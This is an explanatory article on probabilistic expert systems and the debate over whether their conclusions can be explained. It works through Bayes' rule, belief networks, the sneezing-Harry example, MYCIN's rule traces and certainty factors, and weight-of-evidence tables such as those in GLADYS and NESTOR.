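# Probabilistic expert systems and whether their conclusions can be explained

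## What is a probabilistic expert system, and what could it explain?

A probabilistic expert system is a computer program that stores expert knowledge as probabilities and computes how likely each hypothesis is given what the user has observed. Like other expert systems, it gives reasoned guidance on one narrow problem, such as diagnosing a patient's illness or an engine fault. Probabilistic systems date back to the 1960s, and some early ones did well. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, cite a 1970s system for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, compared with an average of 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians.

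When a program gives a patient a 0.9 probability of appendicitis, the physician may still want to know how it got that number before operating. Many builders of rule-based expert systems, which store knowledge as if-then rules (a famous example is MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections), thought that a program using probabilities could not explain this to her. From the mid-1980s, other researchers wrote programs to show that it could. Judging who was right requires knowing what a probabilistic program computes.

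### Bayes' rule and belief networks

Some of the probabilities in these systems come from hospital records or other data. Many are an expert's degrees of belief, so Henrion and colleagues prefer to speak of "expert A's" probability rather than "the" probability. Builders seldom have counts for every event that matters, and data that turn up later can correct the expert's judgement.

A finding is one observed fact, such as a fever, and all the findings together are the evidence. The probability of a hypothesis before the program takes the evidence into account is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and a finding E, with P(H | E) standing for the probability of H given E, it reads:

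P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Writing the same line for "not H" and dividing the first by the second gets rid of P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the finding is irrelevant. Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of one half.

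With several findings, the program can multiply by one ratio after another, but each new ratio has to allow for the findings already included. If a patient may have any combination of ten diseases, and there are ten possible findings, a complete description takes over a million separate probabilities. Early systems avoided this by assuming that each patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings were conditionally independent given the disease. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no information about the other. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, once a doctor knows exactly how diseased a patient's coronary arteries are, the patient's chest pain doesn't help her predict a future heart attack. Under both assumptions, the system needs only 109 probabilities. But patients can have more than one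 disease, and findings can be related in other ways, and critics called the scheme "idiot's Bayes".

Belief networks, which statisticians and computer scientists developed in the 1980s, let a builder assume only the independence that the expert actually believes in. According to *BARD* (2020), a paper on software with which groups can build such networks, it was Judea Pearl's 1988 textbook that launched them as a tool. A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain variables. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and each node comes with its probabilities given its parents (or just its prior, if it has none). The independence lies in the arrows that are missing. Given the values of its parents, a node is independent of every other node that does not descend from it. So the probability of any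 complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each node:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, describe CHILD, a network of realistic size about newborn babies whom other hospitals refer by telephone to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London because they look blue. Its 20 variables run from birth asphyxia through six possible diseases to the signs that the referring paediatrician reports. They have more than a billion joint configurations, but the expert had to supply only 230 numbers. When the user enters a report that the baby's electrocardiogram shows an enlarged left ventricle, the probability of one malformation, in which the heart's outlet to the lungs is blocked, rises from 0.22 to 0.64. Two more findings, from an X-ray and an oxygen measurement, raise it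 to 0.76.

A node with many parents is still expensive, because its table needs an entry for every combination of them. In the QMR network for internal medicine, Spiegelhalter and colleagues note, a single symptom can have up to 80 diseases as parents, and no expert is going to fill in 2⁸⁰ entries. The usual remedy is the noisy-OR, a model in which each cause that is present can produce the effect independently, with its own probability. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If the causes present have strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, then

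P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

and 80 numbers are enough for 80 diseases. Builders often add one more, a "leak", for the chance that something outside the network produces the effect. The leak enters the formula as if it were a cause that is always present.

### A man sneezes in a stranger's house

*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) uses a network small enough to check by hand. Harry is visiting someone he has only just met when he begins to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or there may be a cat nearby, and he is allergic to cats. He then sees small paw marks on the furniture, and later hears a small dog bark in the next room. The task is to judge, after each observation, how likely it is that Harry is getting a cold.

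| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | none | 0.08 |
| Cat | none | 0.1 |
| Dog | none | 0.1 |
| Allergy | cat | 0.8 if there is a cat; no other cause |
| Sneezing | cold, allergy | strength 0.9 each; no other cause |
| Paw marks | cat, dog | strength 0.5 each; other causes 0.1 |
| Barking | dog | 0.5 if there is a dog; no other cause |

Ten numbers, plus the statements that allergy, sneezing and barking have no further causes, specify the whole network. An unrestricted joint distribution over seven yes-or-no variables would take 127 numbers. Sneezing and paw marks are noisy-ORs, so if Harry has both a cold and an allergy, he sneezes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Paw marks have a leak of 0.1, so their probability given a cat and no dog is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, slightly above the cat's strength of 0.5. With both animals it is 0.775. The example is unrealistic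 because only a cold or a cat can make Harry sneeze, but this keeps the calculations short.

Before anything happens, the probability of a cold is 0.08. The probability of an allergy attack is also 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8), which matches Henrion and Druzdzel's stipulation that Harry thought the two about equally unlikely.

Then Harry sneezes. If he has a cold, the probability of sneezing is 0.9 when he has no allergy and 0.99 when he has one, for a weighted average of 0.907. If he has no cold, only an allergy can make him sneeze, and the probability is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The likelihood ratio is 0.907 / 0.072, or 12.6. The prior odds of a cold were 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087, so the posterior odds are 1.10 and the probability of a cold is 0.52.

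The program needs a ratio for the paw marks that takes the sneeze into account. If Harry has no cold, his sneezing must come from an allergy set off by a cat, so a cat is certainly there and the probability of paw marks is 0.57, which allows for the possibility of a dog as well. If he does have a cold, the sneezing doesn't require a cat, and the probability of paw marks is only 0.19. The ratio of 0.19 to 0.57 is one third, which lowers the probability of a cold to 0.27. This is an example of explaining away, in which belief in one cause of an observed effect falls when another cause gains support.

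The barking makes it certain that there is a dog. Given the sneezing and the paw marks, the probability of barking is 0.15 if Harry has a cold and 0.068 if he does not. This ratio of 2.2 raises the probability of a cold again, to 0.45.

| Harry has observed | Likelihood ratio of the new finding | Odds on a cold | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| sneezing | 12.6 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
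| paw marks as well | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| barking as well | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Henrion and Druzdzel give 0.44 for the last of these, the sum of three rounded figures. Calculating from their numbers without rounding first gives 0.448.

A user who sees only the right-hand column has good reason to be puzzled by the last two rows, because in the network neither finding is a cause or an effect of a cold. If Harry had noticed the paw marks before he sneezed, the probability of a cold would have stayed at 0.08, yet after the sneeze the same marks cut it nearly in half. If he had sneezed and heard the dog but not yet looked at the furniture, the probability would have stayed at 0.52. The bark counts in favour of a cold only because he has already seen the paw marks. A bark therefore has no fixed value as evidence, and the user has to consider it together with the other findings. Derks and de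 Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, remark that the results of probabilistic reasoning can look counter-intuitive or wrong, and they give this as a reason why users want an explanation.

People can do this kind of reasoning themselves, though. Henrion and Druzdzel gave volunteers Harry's story without the network's numbers and had them think aloud. Most answered rather easily that a cold was about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw marks, and more likely again after the bark. All three answers agree with the network. The volunteers had a short domestic story and only had to get the direction right, so this is weak evidence about how a physician would respond to a posterior from a network with thousands of nodes. But it suggests that the user of the sneeze network lacks an explanation of how it reached 0.27 and 0.45, and that ordinary people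 can follow that explanation when they are given it.

### What there is to explain

The people who build these systems have used the word "explanation" to mean different things. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) sorts the methods by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning.

Explaining the evidence means finding values of the unobserved variables that would account for what the user has seen. This is usually the most probable explanation, the joint assignment to all the unobserved variables with the highest probability given the evidence. In Harry's case, after the bark, it is that he has an allergy attack but no cold, and that a cat and a dog are present. In medicine, the result is a diagnosis, the disease or diseases that would produce the observed symptoms. This kind of explanation describes the world, not how the program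 reached its conclusion.

Explaining the model means displaying the knowledge that the system holds before it is given a case. Henrion and Druzdzel call this static explanation, and their program does it with sentences such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." Lacave and Díez see two uses for it. Novices can learn about the subject, and experts can find mistakes in the model, as the builders of the medical network HEPAR-II did when they debugged it with an explanation facility. Such mistakes are common enough that Spiegelhalter and colleagues altered 13 of CHILD's 114 probability distributions after seeing its results on textbook cases.

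Explaining the reasoning means justifying what the system concluded from the evidence in a particular case. Henrion and Druzdzel call this dynamic explanation because it is about how beliefs change when evidence arrives. Lacave and Díez include explaining how the program reached its result, why it did not reach a conclusion the user expected, which findings counted against that conclusion, and what the result would have been if a finding had been different. For example, if Harry had searched the furniture after his sneeze and found no paw marks, the network would have given a cold a probability of 0.67.

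Derks and de Waal keep this division and add explanation of decisions, which covers methods that help users judge whether they know enough to act and, if not, what to find out next. They leave explanation of the model out of their own taxonomy because they want to help users understand how and why a prediction came about, and they consider displaying the knowledge base part of building the model.

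Most of the dispute about probabilistic expert systems has been about the reasoning, which is also the main subject here. The other two are still relevant. Nobody can follow the step from the bark to the cold without knowing that dogs leave paw marks, which is part of the model, and some researchers have offered users the most probable explanation as an account of the reasoning.

An explanation of reasoning is comprehensible if its intended reader can follow and use it. Lacave and Díez include this in their definition of explaining, which requires that the receiver end up knowing more about the matter than before. A comprehensible explanation may still be unfaithful to the system, and faithfulness can mean two things. An explanation is faithful to the computation if it reports the steps the program carried out. It is faithful to the model if all its claims are true of the system's probabilities,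 however the program computed them. For example, one program might arrive at 0.45 by adding up the probabilities of all sixteen combinations of cold, cat, allergy and dog, and another by passing intermediate results from node to node along the arrows. "The dog accounts for the paw marks, so a cat is less likely than it was" is true of the network in both cases, even though the first program never takes such a step.

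## Why did many researchers think probabilistic reasoning could not be explained?

The first medical programs to use Bayes' rule, in the 1960s and early 1970s, mostly assumed that each patient had one disease from a fixed list and that findings were independent. These two assumptions, known as "idiot's Bayes", let a program take the findings one at a time. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, says this has the advantage that the program can work out between findings which symptom would be most useful to look for. He also warns that because the probabilities over the list always add up to 1, a patient whose illness is missing from the list still gets a diagnosis from it.

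G. Anthony Gorry's group at MIT built a program that advised on the diagnosis of acute renal failure. It used decision analysis, which combines the probability of each outcome with a measure of how good or bad that outcome would be. The program made good decisions, but Gorry expressed dissatisfaction with it in a 1973 paper. He wrote that decision analysis helped once somebody had reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice of action, but that it could not be the sole basis of a program for clinicians dealing with kidney disease. He was turning to the symbolic methods of artificial intelligence, and he named explanation as one of the main problems still to solve. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand and identify the facts and steps of each deduction so that the expert could correct them.

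A program that reaches a diagnosis by multiplying probabilities from a table does badly by this standard. It has facts and steps, but the steps are multiplications, and a physician who thinks the diagnosis is wrong has to search for the faulty number. Still, Gorry was setting a requirement for any program that clinicians might use, and did not argue that a probabilistic one could never meet it.

His paper had its greatest effect at Stanford, where Edward Shortliffe and others were building MYCIN. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of that project, calls the paper a landmark and says the group began serious work on explanation at about the time it appeared. Clancey and Shortliffe reprinted the paper directly after their own introduction to *Readings in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (1984).

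### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code for the rule the program was working on. At a weekly meeting, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands work. MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism that is making a patient ill. It tries the rules that draw conclusions about that goal. If a rule has a condition that MYCIN cannot yet settle, settling it becomes a new goal, and when there are no more rules to try, MYCIN asks the user. It records every goal and every rule it tries in a "history tree". WHY moves up this tree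 from the current question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to whatever established it. The rules are built from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so MYCIN can translate any rule into English.

In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and that it has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then displays the rest of Rule 037, under which there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the category to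 find the organism's identity. MYCIN cites Rule 027 when the physician asks HOW it established that the organism is facultative, and replies "You said so" when he asks the same about the gram stain.

An explanation that displays the rules a system applied is called a rule trace. It took little extra work to produce, because the text the physician read was a translation of the rules the program ran.

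The 0.8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's score for belief. Certainty factors run from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, and a rule's certainty factor measures how strongly the rule supports its conclusion if its conditions definitely hold. Rule 027 supports "facultative" only to 0.8, yet the answer to the first WHY lists "facultative" as established. If the physician is sure of all the other conditions, MYCIN multiplies this 0.8 by the 0.8 of Rule 037 and gives the bacterial family a score of 0.64, but the reply doesn't show that calculation. So even in MYCIN, the explanation was easy to read partly because it left numbers out.

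In 1981 Randy Teach, an educational psychologist on the project, and Shortliffe published a survey of what physicians would require of a medical expert system before they would consider using it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the 200 physicians surveyed ranked good explanations first. This is understandable, because a physician who acts on a program's advice remains morally and legally responsible for what happens to the patient.

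The survey gave builders a strong reason to care about explanation, but it recorded only what physicians said they wanted. They might still have ignored a system that explained its advice well. The people who ran the survey also came from the project that had done the most to make explanation a selling point. The result doesn't favour rules over probabilities, because a probabilistic program that explained its advice would meet the same demand.

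### Who made the objection?

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper report that developers of symbolic systems have often called it "difficult, if not impossible," to explain reasoning that uses probability theory. They name Davis (1982) and William Clancey (1983) as examples, but reject the view themselves.

This is too strong, at least for Clancey. His article, which appears in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, came out of an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and is mainly about how much those rules failed to explain. The Davis reference is probably "Expert Systems: Where Are We? And Where Do We Go from Here?", in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 3 No. 2 (1982). Davis wrote WHY and HOW, but according to Clancey, he had pointed out as early as 1976 that MYCIN could answer "why" in only one sense of the word.

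Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker also criticised probabilistic methods, in a 1978 paper on medical diagnosis programs. They argued that a program which allowed for every dependence between findings would need a vast number of joint probabilities even for a small problem, while one which assumed that everything was independent would be wrong. This is a reason not to build a probabilistic program, but whether users could understand one is a separate question. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, they say that researchers often took Bayesian probability as the norm but thought it impractical. Belief networks answered much of the 1978 argument, and Szolovits and Pauker later wrote that these networks had made it possible to build medical systems with a correct Bayesian model.

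The view that probabilistic reasoning could not be explained therefore looks more like a common opinion than an argument that any of these authors worked out. People who held it complained that a number does not show the reasons behind it. They also complained that people cannot follow a program that uses Bayes' rule because they do not reason that way themselves, and that such a program combines all the evidence in one calculation, so nobody can tell what each finding contributed.

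### Do numbers hide their reasons?

In the sneeze network, a cat has a 0.8 probability of setting off Harry's allergy, but this number doesn't explain why cats make some people sneeze. Rules can also leave out the reason. One of MYCIN's rules, in Clancey's simplified English, was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. Because the rule didn't include this reason, MYCIN couldn't give it in an explanation.

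Another rule linked meningitis in patients taking corticosteroids to *E. coli* and a few other bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. Again, the rule contained only the premise and the conclusion, without the explanation connecting them. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, found the same gap in a rule that recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug. The rule left out the reason for prescribing both, which is that they work better in combination.

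Clancey also found that MYCIN could not explain its strategy. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which their authors had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. A good physician may have a reason for asking questions in a particular order, and a student who types WHY may want to hear it, but MYCIN could only reply with the rule it was trying to apply. Sometimes a rule's author had a medical reason for the order, as when putting "the infection is meningitis" ahead of "the infection is bacterial", but that reason was not recorded in the system.

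Certainty factors were harder to interpret than an expert's probability, which may be wrong but is clearly a judgement of how likely something is. Clancey writes that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined a judgement of probability with one of costs and benefits, because they also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A user who saw a factor of 0.4 could not tell how much of it reflected the probability of the diagnosis and how much the danger of missing it.

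MYCIN's traces thus showed its computation accurately but left students with little understanding of the medicine. Other programs had the same limitation. Szolovits and Pauker say that all the programs they surveyed in 1978 worked from associations between diseases and symptoms, with no explicit account of how the diseases produced the symptoms. Clancey addressed this by storing the missing knowledge separately: the strategy for choosing questions, the classifications it relies on, and the causal support for each rule. Builders of probabilistic systems can also store this knowledge separately.

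A belief network already contains some of this support if its arrows stand for causes. Harry learns more from a path that runs from cat to allergy to sneezing than from a rule that goes straight from cats to sneezing. But the path stops at the allergy, and if he wanted to know about the immune system, he would need a bigger network. Wallis and Shortliffe observe that every builder has to stop somewhere, because the finer mechanisms are either unknown or don't help solve the problem. It is fair to complain that a bare table of probabilities doesn't include the reasons behind its numbers, but the same complaint is about equally fair against a bare list of rules.

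### Do people reason by Bayes' rule?

There is good evidence that people are bad at calculating with probabilities. Szolovits writes that they tend to be quite poor at working out the joint effect of many factors on a probability, and that patients' judgements of how much an outcome matters to them are inconsistent from one occasion to the next.

This favours rules, however, only if people reason more like MYCIN, and MYCIN's builders did not claim that they do. Scott and colleagues write that a rule-based consultation system "need not be a psychological model" and that it is enough for the program and the expert to use similar knowledge and reach similar answers. Clancey went further, noting that MYCIN searched exhaustively and considered every kind of meningitis whenever a rule mentioned one of them, whereas people may have reasons to concentrate on one hypothesis and choose a question to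 confirm it. He thought this difference raised serious doubts about using MYCIN to interpret what a student was doing or to teach the student how to reason. Henrion and Druzdzel reviewed the question in 1990 and found little evidence that rule-based schemes described human reasoning better than probability did.

Human experts do not set a very clear standard for explanations. Clancey reports that physicians who had to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not say why the rules were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A program that closely imitated these experts would also have trouble explaining itself.

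People can follow arguments they could not have produced. A borrower can understand why a debt has grown so large without being able to calculate compound interest. The same seems to be true of probability, since volunteers reasoned through Harry's story without the network's numbers. Physicians would also need the program less if they combined findings as accurately as Bayes' rule does.

This complaint holds only for the form of an explanation. A page of conditional probabilities is a poor explanation for most readers, so a program that reasons with numbers may have to present its reasoning in some other way. Wallis and Shortliffe asked for much the same from rule-based systems, whose strategy and steps had to make sense to the user even if an expert would approach the problem differently.

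### Does one calculation mix all the evidence together?

A stronger complaint was that a Bayesian program multiplies probabilities together and reports only the result, whereas MYCIN could at least show the rule it had used. Suermondt and Cooper note that a user may face so many findings that she cannot judge their combined effect without knowing which ones matter most.

The reasoning of the early Bayesian programs is less difficult to explain than it seems. When findings are independent given the hypothesis, each has a fixed likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the finding's weight of evidence. A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The log odds of the hypothesis are the prior log odds plus the sum of the weights, so the calculation is easy to itemise in a table. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing dyspepsia that David Spiegelhalter and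 Robin Knill-Jones described in 1984, showed its users such a table. Szolovits adds that one of the scores in INTERNIST, a well-known symbolic program for internal medicine, makes most sense as a scaled log likelihood ratio.

Problems arise when findings interact, as the paw marks and the bark do in Harry's case. Szolovits and Pauker give the medical example of a patient with two diseases, one that raises the concentration of an ion in the blood and one that lowers it. The patient's reading may then be normal. A program that links each disease separately to its usual effect has no sensible way to link the combination to a normal result.

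Certainty factors avoid this trouble only by ignoring it. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y − xy = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

A factor of x can be read as a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − x), so that 0.5 stands for a ratio of 2 and 0.8 for a ratio of 5. Multiplying the ratios for x and y gives 1 / [(1 − x)(1 − y)], and converting this product back into a factor gives MYCIN's formula. On this reading, MYCIN multiplied likelihood ratios as in the odds form of Bayes' rule, but did not adjust any ratio for the findings it had already counted. It thus made the same independence assumption as idiot's Bayes, but the assumption was implicit in the formula, so nobody had to state it.

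Suppose two rules each support a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5, but the second relies on a laboratory report that merely repeats the first rule's evidence. MYCIN combines the two factors into 0.75. The right answer is 0.5, because the repeated report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so adds nothing.

A careful author can prevent this by putting findings that interact into the conditions of a single rule. Harry's case would need one rule for sneezing, paw marks and barking together, another for sneezing and barking without paw marks, and so on. But ten interacting findings, each present or absent, have 1,024 combinations. Szolovits and Pauker had objected to probability because of this same growth in numbers.

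The substitutes for probability had other problems. Szolovits and Pauker recall that MYCIN's group had to revise the certainty factors when they performed poorly in practice, and that a rival scheme by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, which passed likelihood ratios along a network, needed "fudge factors" to stop the experts' estimates from contradicting each other. A rule trace also did not give a good view of the evidence as a whole. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that users had to ask for all the rules MYCIN had used to understand its overall reasoning. Users could get a summary by typing a number after WHY to set the level of detail, but they seldom did.

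A finding's contribution is hard to state when its effect depends on other findings. A rule trace looks clearer in such cases because it presents each rule's contribution as if it were independent of the others, which is sometimes false.

### The choice between reliability and explanation

Opinion had begun to shift by the late 1980s. When Spiegelhalter published a defence of probability in medical expert systems in 1987, GLADYS, a probabilistic program, could already give its users an itemised account of its evidence. *Toward Normative Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) described Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, as one of a growing number of systems that used probability and decision theory to both represent and explain medical knowledge. By 1995 Szolovits, who had once helped make the case against Bayesian methods, considered formal probabilistic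 models the best starting point for analysing uncertainty, though he admitted that this was somewhat controversial.

Builders of expert systems who believed that probabilistic reasoning could not be explained had to choose between a rule-based system, which people could follow but had less reason to trust, and a probabilistic one, which reached sounder conclusions but gave no usable reasons for them. In 1990, Henrion and Druzdzel questioned whether this choice was necessary. They used the example of a man named Harry who sneezes to argue that probabilistic reasoning could be put into terms that people understand.

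## Can a conclusion be broken down into evidence for and against?

From the mid-1980s, builders of probabilistic systems tried several ways of itemising the evidence behind a conclusion. They usually listed weights of evidence instead of likelihood ratios, because people find it easier to add positive and negative numbers than to multiply ratios. The list then shows evidence for the diagnosis on one side and evidence against it on the other.

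### Weights of evidence

Suppose a doctor has two findings, E₁ and E₂, that bear on a hypothesis H. If H is true, the probability of seeing both is P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁), where the second factor is the probability of E₂ in cases that have both H and E₁. If H is false, it is P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H, E₁). Dividing the first product by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the pair. This is the ratio for E₁ times the ratio that E₂ has among cases with E₁. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds, and taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

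ln odds(H | E₁, E₂) = ln odds(H) + W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

The two weights of evidence are

W(H : E₁) = ln [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)]

W(H : E₂ | E₁) = ln [P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁)]

A third finding adds W(H : E₃ | E₁, E₂), and so on. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A weight of 0.69 nats doubles the odds, −0.69 halves them, and 2.30 multiplies them by ten. A total of 0 means even odds.

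*Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* traces the idea to Alan Turing. The statistician I. J. Good later made it widely known and showed why a sum has to take this form. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Good wanted a measure of evidence that depends only on how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The prior and this measure together had to determine the posterior, and the measures of successive findings had to add up. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or a constant multiple of it such as the same logarithm in another base, meets these conditions.

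Weights are also easy to put into words. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a patient who may have the flu. A fever has a weight of 3, which is strong evidence for flu, and the absence of a cough has a weight of −2, which is substantial evidence against it. The absence of nausea has a weight of 0, but it is still worth listing so that a doctor can see that the program took it into account and that it made no difference.

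### The GLADYS table

The best-known early example is the table in GLADYS, the program for dyspepsia (indigestion and related complaints) from Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones's *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984). According to Suermondt and Cooper, the table showed the user which factors contributed to the conclusion and which conflicted with it.

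Dyspepsia suited this approach because doctors could collect the same information from many patients. Crean, Holden and colleagues, including Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, gave a structured questionnaire to 1,540 patients at a referral hospital between 1974 and 1987 (*A database on dyspepsia*, 1994). The most common main diagnosis was duodenal ulcer, at 26 percent. Because the study allowed up to three diagnoses per patient, it makes sense to draw up a separate table for each disease, weighing its presence against its absence.

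For a new patient at a similar clinic, the prior probability of a duodenal ulcer would be 0.26, or −1.05 in log odds. The likelihood ratios in this table are made-up round numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones.

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (26 percent of patients) | – | −1.05 |
| Pain wakes him at night | 3 | +1.10 |
| Eating relieves the pain | 2 | +0.69 |
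| He has never smoked | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Total | | +0.05 |

The total corresponds to a probability of 0.51. A doctor can see that the night pain matters most and that the other two findings cancel out. If she thinks smoking has nothing to do with ulcers, she can cross out that row and get 0.68. Gorry wanted physicians to be able to find and correct the step they disagreed with, and in this table each step is a row. The calculation is also short enough to do without a computer. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues derived an index that gives the chance of an ulcer from 14 simple questions.

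The total is correct only if each weight takes into account the findings above it. For example, if the patient also keeps antacids by his bed, that should add little once the table includes the night pain. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence* describes an early weight-of-evidence system that handled this by discarding findings. It kept the strongest finding, removed every other finding that a statistical test showed to be dependent on it, and repeated the process with what was left. The remaining weights could be added safely, but the program lost any extra evidence from findings that only partly overlapped.

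Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones also discuss logistic discrimination, a statistical method that fits all the weights together, using the records of patients whose diagnosis is known. Findings that largely repeat each other then share the weight. The disadvantage is that a row no longer gives the likelihood ratio of its finding. A doctor who checks the row for night pain against her clinic's figures may get a different number, even though both are correct.

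Builders still use additive weights and have to deal with overlapping evidence. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes a scorer that uses a table of behaviours observed in home videos. Each behaviour has a fixed weight of evidence and counts once, however often it occurs. Social communication behaviours can together contribute at most 1.5 nats. A child screens positive at a total of 1.5 nats and is classed as high-risk at 1.8, so a child can reach the higher category only by also showing restricted or repetitive behaviour.

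Every positive result from this scorer can be traced to particular rows of the table, so the breakdown is faithful to the computation. Because of the cap, though, the table can list a behaviour as evidence even when removing it would not change the result. If a child's social behaviours have weights that add up to 2.0, the scorer counts 1.5, and it still counts 1.5 after a behaviour worth 0.4 is removed. The total also contains no prior, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the child is autistic.

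### Evidence for one diagnosis over another

Doctors often want to know why a program prefers one disease to another. *Answer Justification in Diagnostic Expert Systems* (Reggia, Perricone and colleagues, 1985) used the term "answer justification" for a system's ability to explain how or why it reached its conclusions. Its second part distinguished explaining why a disorder is on the list of possible diagnoses from explaining its rank on that list. Their program did not use Bayes' rule, but *Answer justification in medical decision support systems based on Bayesian classification* (Reggia and Perricone, 1985) addressed the problem for programs that did.

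Weights of evidence can handle a comparison between two diseases with a small change. The builder replaces "not H" with the competing hypothesis throughout, so that each finding's weight becomes

ln [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

and the table starts from the logarithm of P(H₁) / P(H₂). As before, each probability has to be conditional on the findings already entered.

NESTOR, which Gregory Cooper built at Stanford to diagnose disorders that raise blood calcium, could compare hypotheses in two ways. According to Lacave and Díez, its "compare" command showed how each finding affected the relative probability of two hypotheses the user chose, and its "critique" command compared one hypothesis with all the others. Shortliffe noted in a progress report on the project that users could also propose their own diagnoses for these comparisons.

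The choice of comparison can change which findings matter. In the sneeze network, the table for "cold" against "no cold" is close to what "critique" would give. Comparing "cold and no allergy attack" with "allergy attack and no cold" imitates "compare". Both columns below enter the findings in the order Harry observed them.

| Item | Cold against no cold | Cold alone against allergy alone |
|---|---|---|
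| Prior | −2.44 | 0 |
| Sneezing | +2.53 | 0 |
| Paw marks | −1.10 | −1.31 |
| Barking | +0.80 | +0.98 |
| Total | −0.21 | −0.33 |

The first column totals −0.21, which gives the same probability of 0.45 as before. Sneezing is by far the largest item there, because without a cold Harry would probably not be sneezing. It has no weight in the second column, since a cold and an allergy each make him sneeze with probability 0.9. Only the animals help to decide between them. Both columns are faithful to the model, but the first explains why the network concludes that Harry may have a cold, while the second explains why it rates an allergy as slightly more probable.

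Cooper was also unwilling to assume that findings are independent when nobody has checked. In an example from Cooper's *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming*, a cause produces one effect in 60 percent of cases and another in 50 percent, and nobody knows how often the two occur together. They must coincide in at least 10 percent of cases, because 60 and 50 add up to 110, and they can coincide in at most 50 percent. If they were independent, they would coincide in 30 percent. NESTOR kept the whole range from 10 to 50 percent. In more complicated cases, it calculated such ranges using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows.

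The ranges reflect uncertainty more accurately but make NESTOR's conclusions harder to explain. Suppose that under a competing hypothesis the two effects occur together in exactly 30 percent of cases. A program that assumed independence would give the pair a weight of 0, while the range allows anything from −1.10 to +0.51. The user then learns that the available data cannot settle whether the pair counts for or against the hypothesis. Cooper also accepts that NESTOR cannot rank two diagnostic hypotheses if their probability ranges overlap.

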